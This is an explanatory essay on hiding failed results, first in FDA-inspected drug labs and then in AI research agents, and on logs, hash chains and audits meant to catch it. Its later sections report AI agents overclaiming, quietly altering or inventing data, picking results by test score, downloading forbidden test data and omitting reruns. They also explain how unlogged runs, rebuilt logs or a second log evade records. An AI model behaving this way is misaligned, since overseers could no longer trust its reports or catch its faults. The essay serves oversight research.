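Ava's analysts shared one username on a liquid chromatograph, so nobody could tell from the login who had done what. They also had administrator rights, which let them change and delete data. The investigators found deleted gas chromatography files in a computer's recycle bin, which an analyst could have emptied to hide them better. Ava said that an employee had broken its rules, and that a software update had let users bypass access restrictions.

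Older warning letters describe more effective concealment. One, quoted in Ofni Systems' *Warning Letter No Audit Trail Function Was Enabled*, concerns a laboratory that stored injection data in a folder named "Test" with no audit trail. Someone had deleted files from the folder, and the company could not tell what the injections were, who had made them or when the files were deleted.

Ofni Systems' *Data Integrity* quotes another letter about analysts who admitted to setting the computer's clock back and repeating analyses. The laboratory had overwritten or deleted the first results and reported only the passing ones. Changing the clock is particularly harmful because it can put the log's events in the wrong order, even if every entry is still there.

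An audit trail is harder to evade when it keeps running. Ofni Systems' *Warning Letter Failure to Maintain Complete Data* describes a case in which the trail showed that someone had permanently deleted an injection. An analyst then told the investigator that the laboratory routinely made more injections than the procedure required and deleted the undesirable ones. The trail didn't recover the lost result, but it gave the investigator a reason to ask about the deletion.

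Chromatography software also can't record what happened before the sample reached the instrument. Shimoga's quality control manager told inspectors that testing during production happened only when the owner provided samples, and its production manager said staff took samples from arbitrary locations. An owner who controls the samples could choose material likely to pass, and the software would log a genuine injection and result. FDA did not accuse the owner of doing this, but the batch records did not specify how or where staff should take samples, so nobody could rule it out.

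Sometimes a company has failed results on file but does too little about them. Spa De Soleil, a Californian manufacturer of non-prescription skin products, failed to properly investigate 51 unfavourable results between May 2024 and July 2025, according to RAPS's *FDA warns drugmakers over contamination controls, inadequate investigations*. The company also took new samples and retested products to try to get passing results. FDA's *Spa De Soleil, Inc* (2026) lists failure to investigate as the first violation.

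### Why inspectors can find the missing results

Inspectors know roughly which injections to expect in a drug laboratory's log, because each batch has a specification and each test should have a written procedure. An extra injection stands out, and the company has to account for it. Inspectors don't have to prove that the analyst meant to deceive anyone, because the rules require complete data.

They also need a log that the analyst cannot rewrite. FDA recommends giving administrator rights to someone who isn't responsible for the content of the records. The draft European annex is stricter and would deny these rights to anyone involved in making or testing the drugs. This could be awkward at a small company, where the only person who understands the software may also run the tests.

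A set of files prepared for an outside reader would have lacked much of the evidence against Ava. The company had not saved some of the trial chromatograms in its testing system or batch records, and an analyst explained what the vial locations were for. FDA instructs inspectors to watch laboratories at work and examine their raw data. Companies must let inspectors see and copy electronic records, and can't limit them to the final reports.

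Poor records can be costly even if the medicine is fine. US law treats a drug as "adulterated" if the manufacturer's methods or controls fall short of good manufacturing practice, so FDA doesn't have to show that a batch is harmful or too weak. FDA cannot order a drug recall and relies on companies to start one (Hartmann and Oestreich, 2026, *Trends In FDA FY 2025 Warning Letters*). But it can keep a foreign company's products out of the country and withhold approval of new drugs, so hiding a failed test may cost a company far more than discarding a batch.

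### How often FDA cites data problems

The FDA sent 303 warning letters about drugs and biological products in the 2025 fiscal year, 135 of them after inspections. Hartmann and Oestreich found that 47 of those 135 cited inadequate investigation of failures and 33 cited laboratory controls. They give no separate figure for data integrity, the FDA's term for records being complete, consistent and accurate.

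IntuitionLabs' *FDA Form 483 Warning Letter Statistics* compiles estimates from other reviews. Data integrity featured in roughly 80% of FDA warning letters about drug manufacturing in 2016 and 57% in 2018, and in 15% of all warning letters in 2025. The estimated 2025 rate was 60% for Indian sites and 21% for Chinese ones.

The fall from 80% to 15% exaggerates any improvement, because the reviews counted different kinds of letters. More than half of the 303 letters in 2025 did not follow an inspection, and most of those came from reviews of websites, labels and advertising, which would not uncover a deleted chromatogram. If the 15% refers to the same 303 letters, it amounts to about 45 letters, and if all of them followed inspections, the rate among inspection-based letters was about a third. That is still lower than in 2018, so part of the decline may be real, although the reviews also differed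 in what they counted as a data integrity problem.

Large companies get these citations too. RAPS's *FDA cites drug firms for CGMP violations, failing to provide records* describes a letter citing Genzyme Ireland, which makes a haemophilia treatment, for incomplete test data and undocumented test failures.

These figures don't measure how much selective reporting inspectors miss. Ava's activity log showed samples being run from a location for trial injections as early as October 2023, two years before the inspection. Advance warning may also help companies hide problems. IntuitionLabs reports that unannounced inspections abroad found serious deficiencies more than twice as often as announced ones in the United States, but that comparison can't separate the effect of surprise from differences between the countries' factories.

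## Recorders built for AI research agents

Several teams are now building recorders for AI agents, similar to the chromatography software that logs an injection whether or not the analyst likes the result. PROV-AGENT records an agent's prompts and decisions from inside the program that runs the agent. K-Dense BYOK, the research assistant that flags citations of changed files, records the agent from outside, in a log that the agent has no tool to edit.

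### PROV-AGENT

Workflow engines record which task ran and on which data. Some agent software saves prompts and replies, but usually separately. If a language model misreads a number and a simulation then uses it, someone who finds the bad output has no link to follow back to the prompt. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the PROV vocabulary to join the two kinds of record.

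In this scheme, an AI agent is one kind of PROV agent. Each call to a language model or a tool (a function the agent can call, for instance to score a simulation) is an activity. The prompt, the reply and the resulting decision are entities. The record also describes the model, including its name, provider and temperature (a setting that controls how much its replies vary).

To capture this, a programmer adds one line above each tool function, much as in AiiDA, and puts a wrapper around the object that sends prompts to the model. Whenever the tool runs, the software saves its inputs and outputs. If the tool calls the model, the wrapper saves the prompt and the reply, and the software links them to that run.

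Souza and colleagues demonstrate this on a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which builds a part layer by layer. A physics model predicts the result of each option for the next layer, and a program scores the options. An agent then asks GPT-4o which option to use, taking its own earlier decisions into account, so a mistake on layer 2 can affect every later layer. A user who notices a strange decision on layer 2 can use the record to look up the scores available to the agent, the prompt and the model's reply, and then search for later decisions that relied on the mistake.

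The record is useful to an overseer because it includes the options the agent turned down. Suppose the researcher in the tutoring study had written a program that hands an agent all 20 tables and asks it to choose one. PROV-AGENT would link all 20 to the choice, recording the selection step that PROV permits but doesn't require. This depends on the program having one clear moment of choice. An agent exploring data freely may never reach one, because it tries an analysis, rejects the result and moves on.

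There is little evidence that this works. The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development, so the example queries ran on a workflow that imitates the planned one. Souza and colleagues did not plant errors to see whether people could find them, and they did not measure how much of the agent's activity the software captured.

Recording from inside the program also misses any function without the extra line and any model call that bypasses the wrapper. This is a serious weakness for a research agent that writes its own code, because the agent can write and run an analysis script that uses neither the line nor the wrapper. It matters little for a printer whose engineers wrote all the tools.

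Souza and colleagues treat the model's reply as the reasoning behind a decision, but a model can give an explanation that had little to do with its choice. Alnasir notes that many scientific workflows instead base decisions on numerical models that have no prompts or conversations to record. Records of those decisions may need to include the model's version, its estimate of its own uncertainty, and the decision rule.

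### K-Dense BYOK

The company K-Dense designed its recorder partly in response to a problem it had found in its own benchmark. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave each of nine AI models the opening requests from 178 real sessions on the company's web platform. Three AI judges assessed each of the 1,602 runs, using the transcript and any files the agent had left. The most common fault was overclaiming, where an agent claims more than its work supports, which the judges flagged in 31.4% of their 4,806 assessments. In 47.9% of runs, the agent finished without leaving any files.

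The 31.4% is the rate of complaints by AI judges, not a direct count of false statements. The requests had no reference answers, and the judges agreed much more on which models were best than on how good each one was. The models also ran without K-Dense's own scientific tools. Still, if the true rate is close to a third, an overseer can't rely on an agent's description of its own work.

K-Dense BYOK runs on the researcher's own computer with whichever model the researcher chooses. Each time the agent acts, the application adds a line to a plain-text log with the tool and its inputs, the time, the run, the model, and the files the agent read or wrote. The line also includes each file's SHA-256 fingerprint, a code computed from the file's contents. If the logged fingerprint of the pupils' marks matches that of the file the researcher later publishes, the two files are identical.

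A fingerprint identifies a file's contents without preserving them. If the agent keeps overwriting one script, the log may show that 20 versions existed, but an overseer can read the 19 overwritten ones only if someone saved copies.

The application can't always tell which action changed which file, so it labels every link between them:

- **Observed** covers files that a tool names when it reads or writes them. When the agent runs a script, the application can't see inside it, so it compares the project folder before and after. It labels the changes it finds as observed too, if no neighbouring action could have caused them.
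- **Inferred** covers changes that might belong to a neighbouring action. If two scripts finish almost together and a new table appears, the application doesn't guess which script made it.
- **Declared** means that only the model says the link exists. The application never upgrades this label.

These labels let an overseer give the agent's own statements less weight than events the application saw. The recorder is also open about several of its limits:

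| Limit | What the log does beyond it |
|---|---|
| 20,000 files scanned per comparison | Marks the step as too large to compare fully |
| 512 MB per fingerprinted file | Keeps the file's size and time stamp, and marks it as not fingerprinted |
| 200 file links per step | Drops the extra links and reports how many |
| 4 KB of tool inputs per step | Stores a shortened preview |

Other gaps don't show in the record. The application checks a file's size and modification time to see whether it has changed, so it misses a rewrite that preserves both. It can also miss a command's output if the command finishes before the application has completed its first survey of the folder. It doesn't yet record steps that run on remote computers. If the agent delegates work to a second agent, the application reconstructs what the second agent did from that agent's own record, but it misses any work the second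 agent delegates to a third.

According to the makers, the log's largest gap is the software environment. The log does not record random seeds or the versions of Python and its libraries. Missing or unusable packages were the main reason published notebooks failed to run, so a log without this information will often not be enough to repeat an analysis.

The log treats each command as a single step, which may matter more for cherry-picking. An agent could write one script that runs all 20 tutoring analyses and saves only the significant one. The log would show one command and one table. An overseer would have to read the script to find the other 19, which would work only if nobody had overwritten it.

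### The agent's own account

K-Dense BYOK keeps a separate notebook in which the agent explains what it thinks it is doing. The agent labels each entry as a hypothesis, method, observation, decision or note, and can link an observation to the hypothesis it supports or refutes. If the agent corrects an entry, the original stays visible with a line through it. The researcher's comments go in a different file.

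An overseer with both records can compare them, as the FDA's investigators did with Shimoga's two sets of test records. If the log shows 20 runs of an analysis script and only one appears in the notebook, the overseer can ask about the other 19.

The notebook also labels each hypothesis as open, supported or refuted based on the latest entry for or against it, which could mislead a hurried reader. If the agent recorded 19 analyses as evidence against the tutoring scheme and then one in its favour, the notebook would show the hypothesis as "supported". The earlier entries would still be there, but a reader would have to open them.

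The makers compared K-Dense BYOK with two other research platforms, Anthropic's Claude Science and Phylo's Biomni Lab, on 20 research tasks. K-Dense BYOK scored 86.0% for scientific quality, compared with 74.8% for Claude Science and 64.9% for Biomni Lab. For research execution, which covers whether someone else could regenerate and trace the work, it scored 64.5%, compared with 26.0% and 38.3%. But the makers designed and ran the test themselves, and scored it with a single AI judge that could tell which platform had produced each output. They disclose this and call for independent replication.

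The comparison did not test the log either. The judge scored the folder of results that a collaborator would receive, and neither the rubric nor the accompanying file check was designed to assess the log or the notebook, so the results are no evidence that the log helps anyone catch an overclaim. They do show that a record can exist without reaching the overseer. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Science keeps the code and software environment behind each figure inside the application, but none of the 20 folders it produced included a record of the environment.

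### Who proposed and who decided

When people and agents work together, an overseer may also want to know who had an idea and who approved it. Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, tried to recover this from three sessions at a Brookhaven National Laboratory X-ray source. One scientist directed a team of Claude agents for more than 50 hours in total. Separate agents ran the instrument, analysed the data and chose where to measure next, and a lead agent coordinated them. The software kept every message the scientist and the agents exchanged.

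An audit agent read the transcripts after the fact and listed each idea, decision, finding and correction with the participant responsible. Nobody had logged proposals and approvals as they happened. The agent also recorded whether the team had adopted, deferred or declined each idea, and linked decisions to the code changes that carried them out. At least two of three AI verifiers had to agree on each link.

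One of the reconstructed chains concerns a setting that had no effect. The team had set the smallest distance between measurements to 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. The scientist then saw from a plot that the measurements were still 0.05 mm apart, and the agent that chose positions found and fixed the fault in the code. Someone reading only a record of the settings would have had no reason to suspect a fault.

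The scientist wrote less than 1% of the text but proposed about a fifth of the ideas. Of the ideas that someone decided on in a later message, the scientist decided about a third. Counting words would badly understate the human contribution here, and a company's claim that an AI system did nearly all the work could understate it in the same way.

These totals are more reliable than any single attribution. Luthra and colleagues asked a person and two OpenAI models to check samples of the chains, and counted a chain as correct only if every link and name in it was right. The models confirmed 79% to 94% of chains, depending on the type, and the person confirmed 62% to 86%. An overseer who wants to know who supplied the key idea for a particular result should therefore read the original messages.

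The transcripts make that possible. They include the old and new text of each change an agent made with its editing tools, so an overseer can recover earlier versions that a fingerprint would only identify. Less detailed records may not be enough to reconstruct decisions. Luthra and colleagues cite research on atomic force microscopes, which found that people's reasons for their decisions could not be fully recovered from the instruments' event logs.

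### How a hash chain reveals edits

An overseer also needs to know whether anyone has changed a record since the work was done. K-Dense BYOK only adds lines to its log, but the log is a text file in the project folder, so the researcher could edit it outside the application. The agent could probably edit it too. It has no tool for writing to the log, but it can run commands with the researcher's permissions, and the published description mentions nothing that would stop such a command from changing the file.

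A hash chain makes edits like these visible. Each entry gets a code computed from its own contents and the code of the entry before it. *Mandato* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what agents may do, gives a formula that simplifies to

h_i = H(h_(i−1) ∥ r_i)

Here r_i is the content of entry i, h_i is its code, ∥ joins two pieces of data end to end, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256.

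SHA-256 is too laborious to work out by hand, but a toy version shows the idea. Take the previous code, multiply it by 7, add the p-value in hundredths, and keep the last two digits. Starting from 0, a log of three tutoring analyses looks like this:

| Entry | Result | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p = 0.41 | 7 × 0 + 41 = 41 | 41 |
| 2 | p = 0.22 | 7 × 41 + 22 = 309 | 09 |
| 3 | p = 0.03 | 7 × 9 + 3 = 66 | 66 |

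If someone later changes the first p-value to 0.04, its code should become 04, which would make the second code 50 and the third 53. The log still contains 41, 09 and 66, so anyone who repeats the arithmetic will notice the change. Deleting the second entry also breaks the chain, because the third code should then be 90.

The toy rule has only 100 possible codes, so a forger could easily find a different entry that gives the same code. SHA-256 has 2^256 possible codes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same code. The method is well established, and *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping.

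K-Dense BYOK does not appear to chain the entries in either its log or its notebook with hashes. Its makers describe log lines that contain the hashes of files, but not the hash of the previous line. The notebook links observations to the hypotheses they bear on, but these links would not reveal an edit. The file hashes can show that a results table has changed since it was logged, as long as nobody has also changed the log line.

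*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a hash-chained log for a system that decides which tools an AI agent may use. Each row contains a sequence number, its own hash and the previous row's hash. A checking program recomputes the chain from the beginning and reports the first fault, distinguishing a missing sequence number from a wrong link or altered contents.

### What a hash chain misses

A chain protects only the entries in it. If the researcher runs 19 analyses with the recorder switched off and logs the twentieth, the chain has one entry and passes every check. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes another chained log for agents and states explicitly that completeness is not one of its goals. *Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify both completeness and integrity without trusting the operator. That can be true only of actions that pass through the system, because any other action leaves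 no entry to check.

The owner of the log can also rebuild it. In the toy example, the researcher could delete all three entries and start a new chain containing only p = 0.03. Its code would be 03, and the arithmetic would be correct. Removing entries from the end is even easier because the remaining codes don't need to change. If the fourteenth tutoring analysis was the significant one and the agent then ran six more, someone could remove those six without breaking the chain.

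An overseer can detect rebuilding and cutting only if someone other than the researcher holds a copy of the latest code. The researcher can send the code to an independent timestamping service, which returns a signed statement of the code and the time. The service never sees the analyses. If it signed 66 on Monday and the researcher presents a log on Friday that ends in 03, without the code 66 anywhere in it, the overseer can tell that the log has been rebuilt or cut since Monday.

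Such timestamps also make it hard to backdate a plan. They work best when they are frequent, because a researcher who gets only one, at the end of the project, can rebuild the log at any point before then. In *Mandato*, the system seals and timestamps batches of entries at intervals.

Timestamps don't stop a researcher from keeping two logs, getting both stamped and showing the overseer the better one. A transparency log can help, because it is a public list that people can add entries to but can't remove them from without being noticed. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) cites Certificate Transparency, a public log of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. If laboratories had to register every study's log on such a list under their own name, an overseer could look for a second one. A laboratory could still leave the second log unregistered, so this works only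 if other evidence can show that it exists.

A transparency log usually arranges its hashes in a Merkle tree. The software combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash covers the whole list. Proving that an entry is in a list of a million takes about 20 hashes, so an overseer doesn't need to download the whole list. The list has to be outside the laboratory's control. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* points out that an append-only log inside the operator's organisation may reveal tampering but still requires people to trust the operator.

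### Records that somebody else keeps

None of these methods can reveal an unlogged run. To find one, an overseer needs a record that neither the researcher nor the agent produced. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, illustrates this with an invented company that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm it in the chat window. The company's mail gateway shows that the email went out, but the server that issues formal approvals has no approval for it. The claim therefore fails under the company's policy, and the agent's log alone could not have shown this.

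The company that supplies a research agent's model counts the requests and the amount of text it processes so that it can bill the customer. The researcher can't edit these figures, so an auditor can check the agent's log against them. If the log shows 40 model calls in an afternoon and the provider counted 700, the auditor has good reason to ask about the other 660.

However, a usage record shows little about what the agent did. A single reply from the model can contain a script that runs 20 analyses, and the extra 660 calls might belong to another project on the same account. K-Dense BYOK also works with models that run on the researcher's own computer, in which case no provider has a usage record to check.

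An AI company that monitors its own agents has the same problem, because its monitoring covers only the runs that someone has connected to it.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging from December 2027, but overseers may not be able to answer their questions from those logs. As Zhao points out, the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. Zhao wants whoever makes a claim to fix four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and dates the claim covers, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

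Under Zhao's approach, it is much easier to disprove a claim than to support it. For example, one authenticated record of a second analysis contradicts the claim that an agent ran only one analysis of the tutoring data, even if every other record is lost. To support the claim, an overseer needs evidence that the records captured every analysis that ran. If there is neither that evidence nor an authenticated record of a second analysis, Zhao's verdict is "undecidable", and the auditor should say which record is missing.

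## Auditing papers by AI scientist systems with and without their logs

People build recorders for AI agents hoping that an overseer with the log will catch faults that an overseer with only the paper would miss. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested this in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, using papers by AI scientist systems, which are programs that use language models to carry out a whole research project, from the idea to the finished paper. An AI auditor that read only the papers did about as well as guessing. When it also had the logs and code, it was right about three-quarters of the time.

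The test used two systems with public code. Agent Laboratory works through fixed stages such as literature review, planning, experiments and report writing, and a person can step in at any stage. The AI Scientist v2 explores a branching tree of experiments without human help. One of its papers passed peer review for a workshop at ICLR, a major machine learning conference.

### A task with no answers online

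Luo and colleagues needed a task that no language model had seen in training, because a system that remembers a known result can appear to have discovered it. They invented one called Symbolic Pattern Reasoning. Each example is a row of symbols such as red triangles and blue squares, and some rows satisfy a hidden rule. For instance, the rule might require exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol. The AI scientist system has to design and train a model that predicts which rows satisfy the rule.

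Machine learning researchers normally split their data into three parts. They train a model on the training set, use the validation set to choose between versions, and use the test set once, at the end, to estimate how well the chosen version works on new data. If they instead choose the version with the best test score, part of that score is luck, as with the private variants on Chatbot Arena.

Luo and colleagues looked for four faults: choosing easy benchmarks (datasets for comparing methods), letting test data leak into training, reporting whichever metric looks best, and trying several candidates on the test set but reporting only the winner (post-hoc selection).

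### Easy datasets and undisclosed changes to the data

For the benchmark test, Luo and colleagues built 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them random names and shuffled the list for every run. Each system had to choose four. In some runs it could also see an invented "best previous accuracy" for each dataset. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list, largely regardless of difficulty, in 82% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 preferred easy datasets when it could see the accuracies. The easiest of five difficulty levels made up 47% of its choices in those runs, compared with 18% in the others.

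Neither Agent Laboratory nor The AI Scientist v2 seemed to choose metrics to make its results look better. Luo and colleagues defined two versions of accuracy, one giving more weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many different colours. They then corrupted the test labels so that one version came out lower. When the instructions listed the shape version first, Agent Laboratory reported only that one in all 20 runs, whether it was higher or lower. When the colour version came first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither in 16 of 40 runs and substituted other measures, such as training loss.

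To test for leaked data, Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. Even a model that had learned the rule perfectly could then score only about 80% or 70%, so a higher score would suggest that the system had trained on the test set. They ran each system 20 times and found no case of this, but they found undisclosed changes to the data. In one run, Agent Laboratory scored 71% against a limit of 70%, and its code showed that it had used only part of the dataset. Five runs of The AI Scientist v2 also exceeded the limit, three of them with a score of 100%. In those runs, the system had sampled the data or generated new data. A reader might mistake a score of 100% for a breakthrough over the previous best of 80%.

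Another Agent Laboratory run scored 66% using a dataset that the system had invented. According to the log, it did this to save time. The score was below the limit and therefore not suspicious, so an overseer would have had to read the code or the log to notice. Neither of the two Agent Laboratory papers disclosed the change, and some of the papers by The AI Scientist v2 didn't either. Using invented data without disclosing it comes close to fabrication, even if the system did it only to finish faster.

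### How the systems choose which result to report

Both systems produce several candidates and use a reward function to select which one to develop or report. The reward function receives each candidate's plan, code and results, including its test score, so the choice can be based on data that should be kept for the final check.

To find out whether the reward function uses test scores, Luo and colleagues took 20 projects and picked five candidates from each. Each project's candidates ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then copied each set and reversed the order of the test scores, leaving the training and validation scores unchanged. If the original test scores were 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50, the candidate with the best training score would now show 50 and the one with the worst would show 90. The reward function chose from each version ten times, which gave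 200 trials per version for each system. If it ignored test scores, it would choose the same candidates from both versions.

| Candidate, by training and validation scores | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
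| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 never chose the worst-trained candidate from the original sets, but chose it in 49% of trials once that candidate had the best test score. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%. The difference may be because The AI Scientist v2 compares all five candidates at once, which could make a high test score stand out more, while Agent Laboratory scores each one separately. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

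Luo and colleagues' significance tests treat the 200 trials as independent, although they are ten repeats on each of 20 projects. This makes the results look more certain than they are, but a change from 0% to 49% is too large for that to matter much.

It is harder to say how much this inflates scores in real papers, because candidates that do badly in training and very well on the test set must be rare. By luck alone, the best of five equally good candidates scores an average of 1.16 standard deviations above its true accuracy. With 10,000 test examples, as in this experiment, and an accuracy of about 80%, one standard deviation is 0.4 percentage points, so luck adds about half a point to the best score. With 500 examples it adds about two points. Both figures are upper estimates, since the candidates share a test set. The inflation would be larger for a system that tries hundreds of candidates.

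### The audit experiment

For each of the four faults, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without. The auditor, a May 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, received a description of the task and the fault, with rules for spotting it, and had to answer yes or no. They tested it under two conditions, with the paper alone and with the paper, trace logs and code.

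| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Faults detected, paper alone / with logs and code | False alarms, paper alone / with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 67% / 87% | 52% / 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 47% / 83% | 56% / 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 42% / 76% | 44% / 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% | 32% / 67% | 25% / 27% |
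| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 47% / 78% | 44% / 30% |

The auditor caught 67% of cases of post-hoc selection with the logs and code, and 32% without them. False alarms fell for the other three faults but not for this one. A log full of discarded attempts may look suspicious even when the system properly used the validation set to choose among its attempts.

Luo and colleagues report p-values below 0.0000001 for all four improvements, using Fisher's exact test. For post-hoc selection, however, the same test on the published accuracies gives about 0.001. That improvement is still very unlikely to be due to chance.

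### If one paper in ten is affected

Half of the projects in the audit had post-hoc selection bias, which is convenient for an experiment but may be far from the rate in practice. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 AI-generated papers, and 100 of them have this bias. With logs and code, the auditor flags 67 of those 100 but also 243 of the other 900, so about 22% of its 310 flags are right. With the papers alone, it flags 32 affected papers and 225 unaffected ones, so about 12% of its flags are right.

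More generally, suppose a share p of papers has the fault, the auditor detects a share D of them, and it wrongly flags a share F of the rest. The share of flags that are right is

pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

When the audit uses papers alone, an editor has to examine an average of eight flagged papers to find an affected one. Because 10% of papers are affected, picking at random would take ten, so this audit is barely worth running. Adding logs and code reduces the number to between four and five, which is a useful improvement, but a journal still couldn't fairly reject a paper just because the auditor flagged it. The auditor also misses 33 affected papers, so a paper that passes still has about a 5% chance of having the fault.

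A journal would presumably want to check for all four faults, which makes a false alarm much more likely. If the false alarms were independent, a paper with none of the faults would get at least one flag 77% of the time, even with logs and code. If they overlapped, the rate would be lower, but at least 42%, which is the false-alarm rate for easy benchmarks alone.

### Injected faults and honest logs

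Data leakage and metric misuse were so rare in the systems' own work that Luo and colleagues added them to finished projects by hand. To create leakage, they changed the code so that the training set included the test set, then altered the logs to match. The auditor therefore had logs that accurately described the fault. Someone trying to hide leakage would not provide such a log, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss faults that never appear in the logs.

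They describe changing the code and logs but not the papers. If they left the papers unchanged, the auditor that saw only the paper had no trace of the fault to find. Its accuracy on these two faults, 45.5% and 49%, is about what guessing would produce.

The auditor always got the logs and code together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Luo and colleagues suggest that logs help most with detecting selection and code with detecting leakage, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. Ding and colleagues found that developers release code far more often than traces, so if code alone gives most of the benefit, overseers could already get that benefit for most systems.

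The published prompt for post-hoc selection describes that fault correctly but ends with a question about whether the paper involves "data leakage". If Luo and colleagues used this wording, the auditor may have answered the wrong question in some cases, and the 67% figure could be too low.

### Stronger auditors

The auditor and the systems it checked are now old. No exact replication on newer systems appears to exist, but several studies from 2026 cover parts of the same question.

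AI auditors have become much better at finding errors. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured how many errors AI models find in policy evaluation papers. The first reasoning models found around 30%. About 18 months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% on the part of the benchmark with single errors. The 99% figure does not count false alarms, which were the larger problem in the journal example.

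A stronger auditor still needs the log. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) took 50 claims from the reports of each of three AI research systems and altered 25 in each set to make the results look better. They asked GPT-5.6-Sol to find the altered claims and scored it with F1, which combines the share of flags that were right with the share of altered claims found and has a maximum of 1. With the structured records of their own system, DiscoveryAgent, the auditor scored 0.965. With only the reports, it scored between 0.135 and 0.315, depending on the system. Flagging every claim would have scored 0.67, and scores as low as the auditor's mean it must have missed most of the altered claims.

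This gap is much larger than the one Luo and colleagues found, but logs are also better suited to this task. The auditor had to compare an altered number with a genuine record, whereas an auditor looking for post-hoc selection has to judge whether the system made a choice properly.

The organisation of the log mattered too. In the records of a general coding agent, all three auditors missed that a report had dropped a warning. The agent had used the same validation set to choose its model and to evaluate it, a form of post-hoc selection. The evidence was in the log but spread over several experiments. In the records of another system, Kosmos, only three of six auditors noticed that a report had raised a figure from 44.3% to 58.7%, because the summary pointed to a different file for the true value.

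Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to find errors that the researchers had inserted into a paper. Four had the paper and code, and the other four also had the research records and an AI agent to search them. In the first group, one of 21 reported findings matched an inserted error, compared with 14 of 33 in the second. This is weak evidence, because each group had only four people and the effect of the records can't be separated from that of the agent. Still, it suggests that code without logs may be little help to a human reviewer with limited time.

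The same records exposed a fault in DiscoveryAgent's work. The system was predicting the effects of mutations on proteins and had been instructed not to download the test data. An audit agent traced some saved predictions to a download of that data and identified the round of research in which it happened. Queen and colleagues went back to the last clean checkpoint, blocked the relevant addresses and reran the work from there.

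### Faults that newer agents produce by themselves

Inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, so studies of agents' unaltered work are a useful check. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents write 117 computer science papers and compared each paper with the files behind it. They found mismatches with the results or code in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. Some of Kimi Code's papers reported comparisons it had never run.

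An AI reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as human submissions to ICLR. Reviewers with access to the code and logs scored them 0.85 points lower. The two reviews used different AI systems and instructions, so access to the files may not explain the whole drop. AI reviewers had similar trouble with statistical reports in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, where they passed 86% of them.

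The usefulness of an audit depends heavily on which agent did the work, since mismatch rates range from 5% to 77% across agents. If post-hoc selection were as common as these mismatches, about 12% of the flags from Luo and colleagues' auditor would be correct for Codex and 89% for Kimi Code, even if the auditor had logs and code in both cases.

Faults may be even more common in the full record of an agent's work. In *RIDAR*, Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026) built a detector from two AI agents, one that proposes violations of research integrity and another that checks the evidence for each. They tested it on 60 real agent logs, averaging nearly 800 steps each, that 17 researchers had annotated. The annotations supported 87.1% of the detector's findings, and the detector found 83.3% of the violations the annotators had marked. Siow and colleagues then ran it on 300 logs from six combinations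 of models and agent software, and it reported at least one violation in 299 of them. Misreported results and inflated claims of contribution made up more than half of the findings.

At that rate, a journal editor learns almost nothing from hearing that an auditor flagged a violation, because nearly every project has one. The editor needs to know which step was wrong and whether it changed the result. Siow and colleagues' detector does point to the log lines that support each finding. The rate may be lower elsewhere, because Siow and colleagues made some violations easier than usual by leaving the test answers where the agents could open them.

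Some checks need no AI auditor. *VeriLoop* (Yang, Shi and Fang, 2026) describes a program that compares the numbers in a paper's tables with those in the logs. They ran it on seven papers that showcase the AI-Researcher system. In three of them, it found 25 numbers in all that were missing from the logs or higher than the logged results. An overseer can ask where a missing number came from, though its absence does not prove fabrication, because the log may be incomplete. Like rerunning published code, this kind of check cannot detect cherry-picking.

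### Reruns that the write-ups left out

In an experiment by the research group Epoch AI, newer agents selected lucky results and left this out of their reports (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The group gave 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to each of two agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Each had to invent a new way to train a language model further after its initial training. Epoch AI then compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Adjusted for its slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, while Fable 5's didn't improve performance at all.

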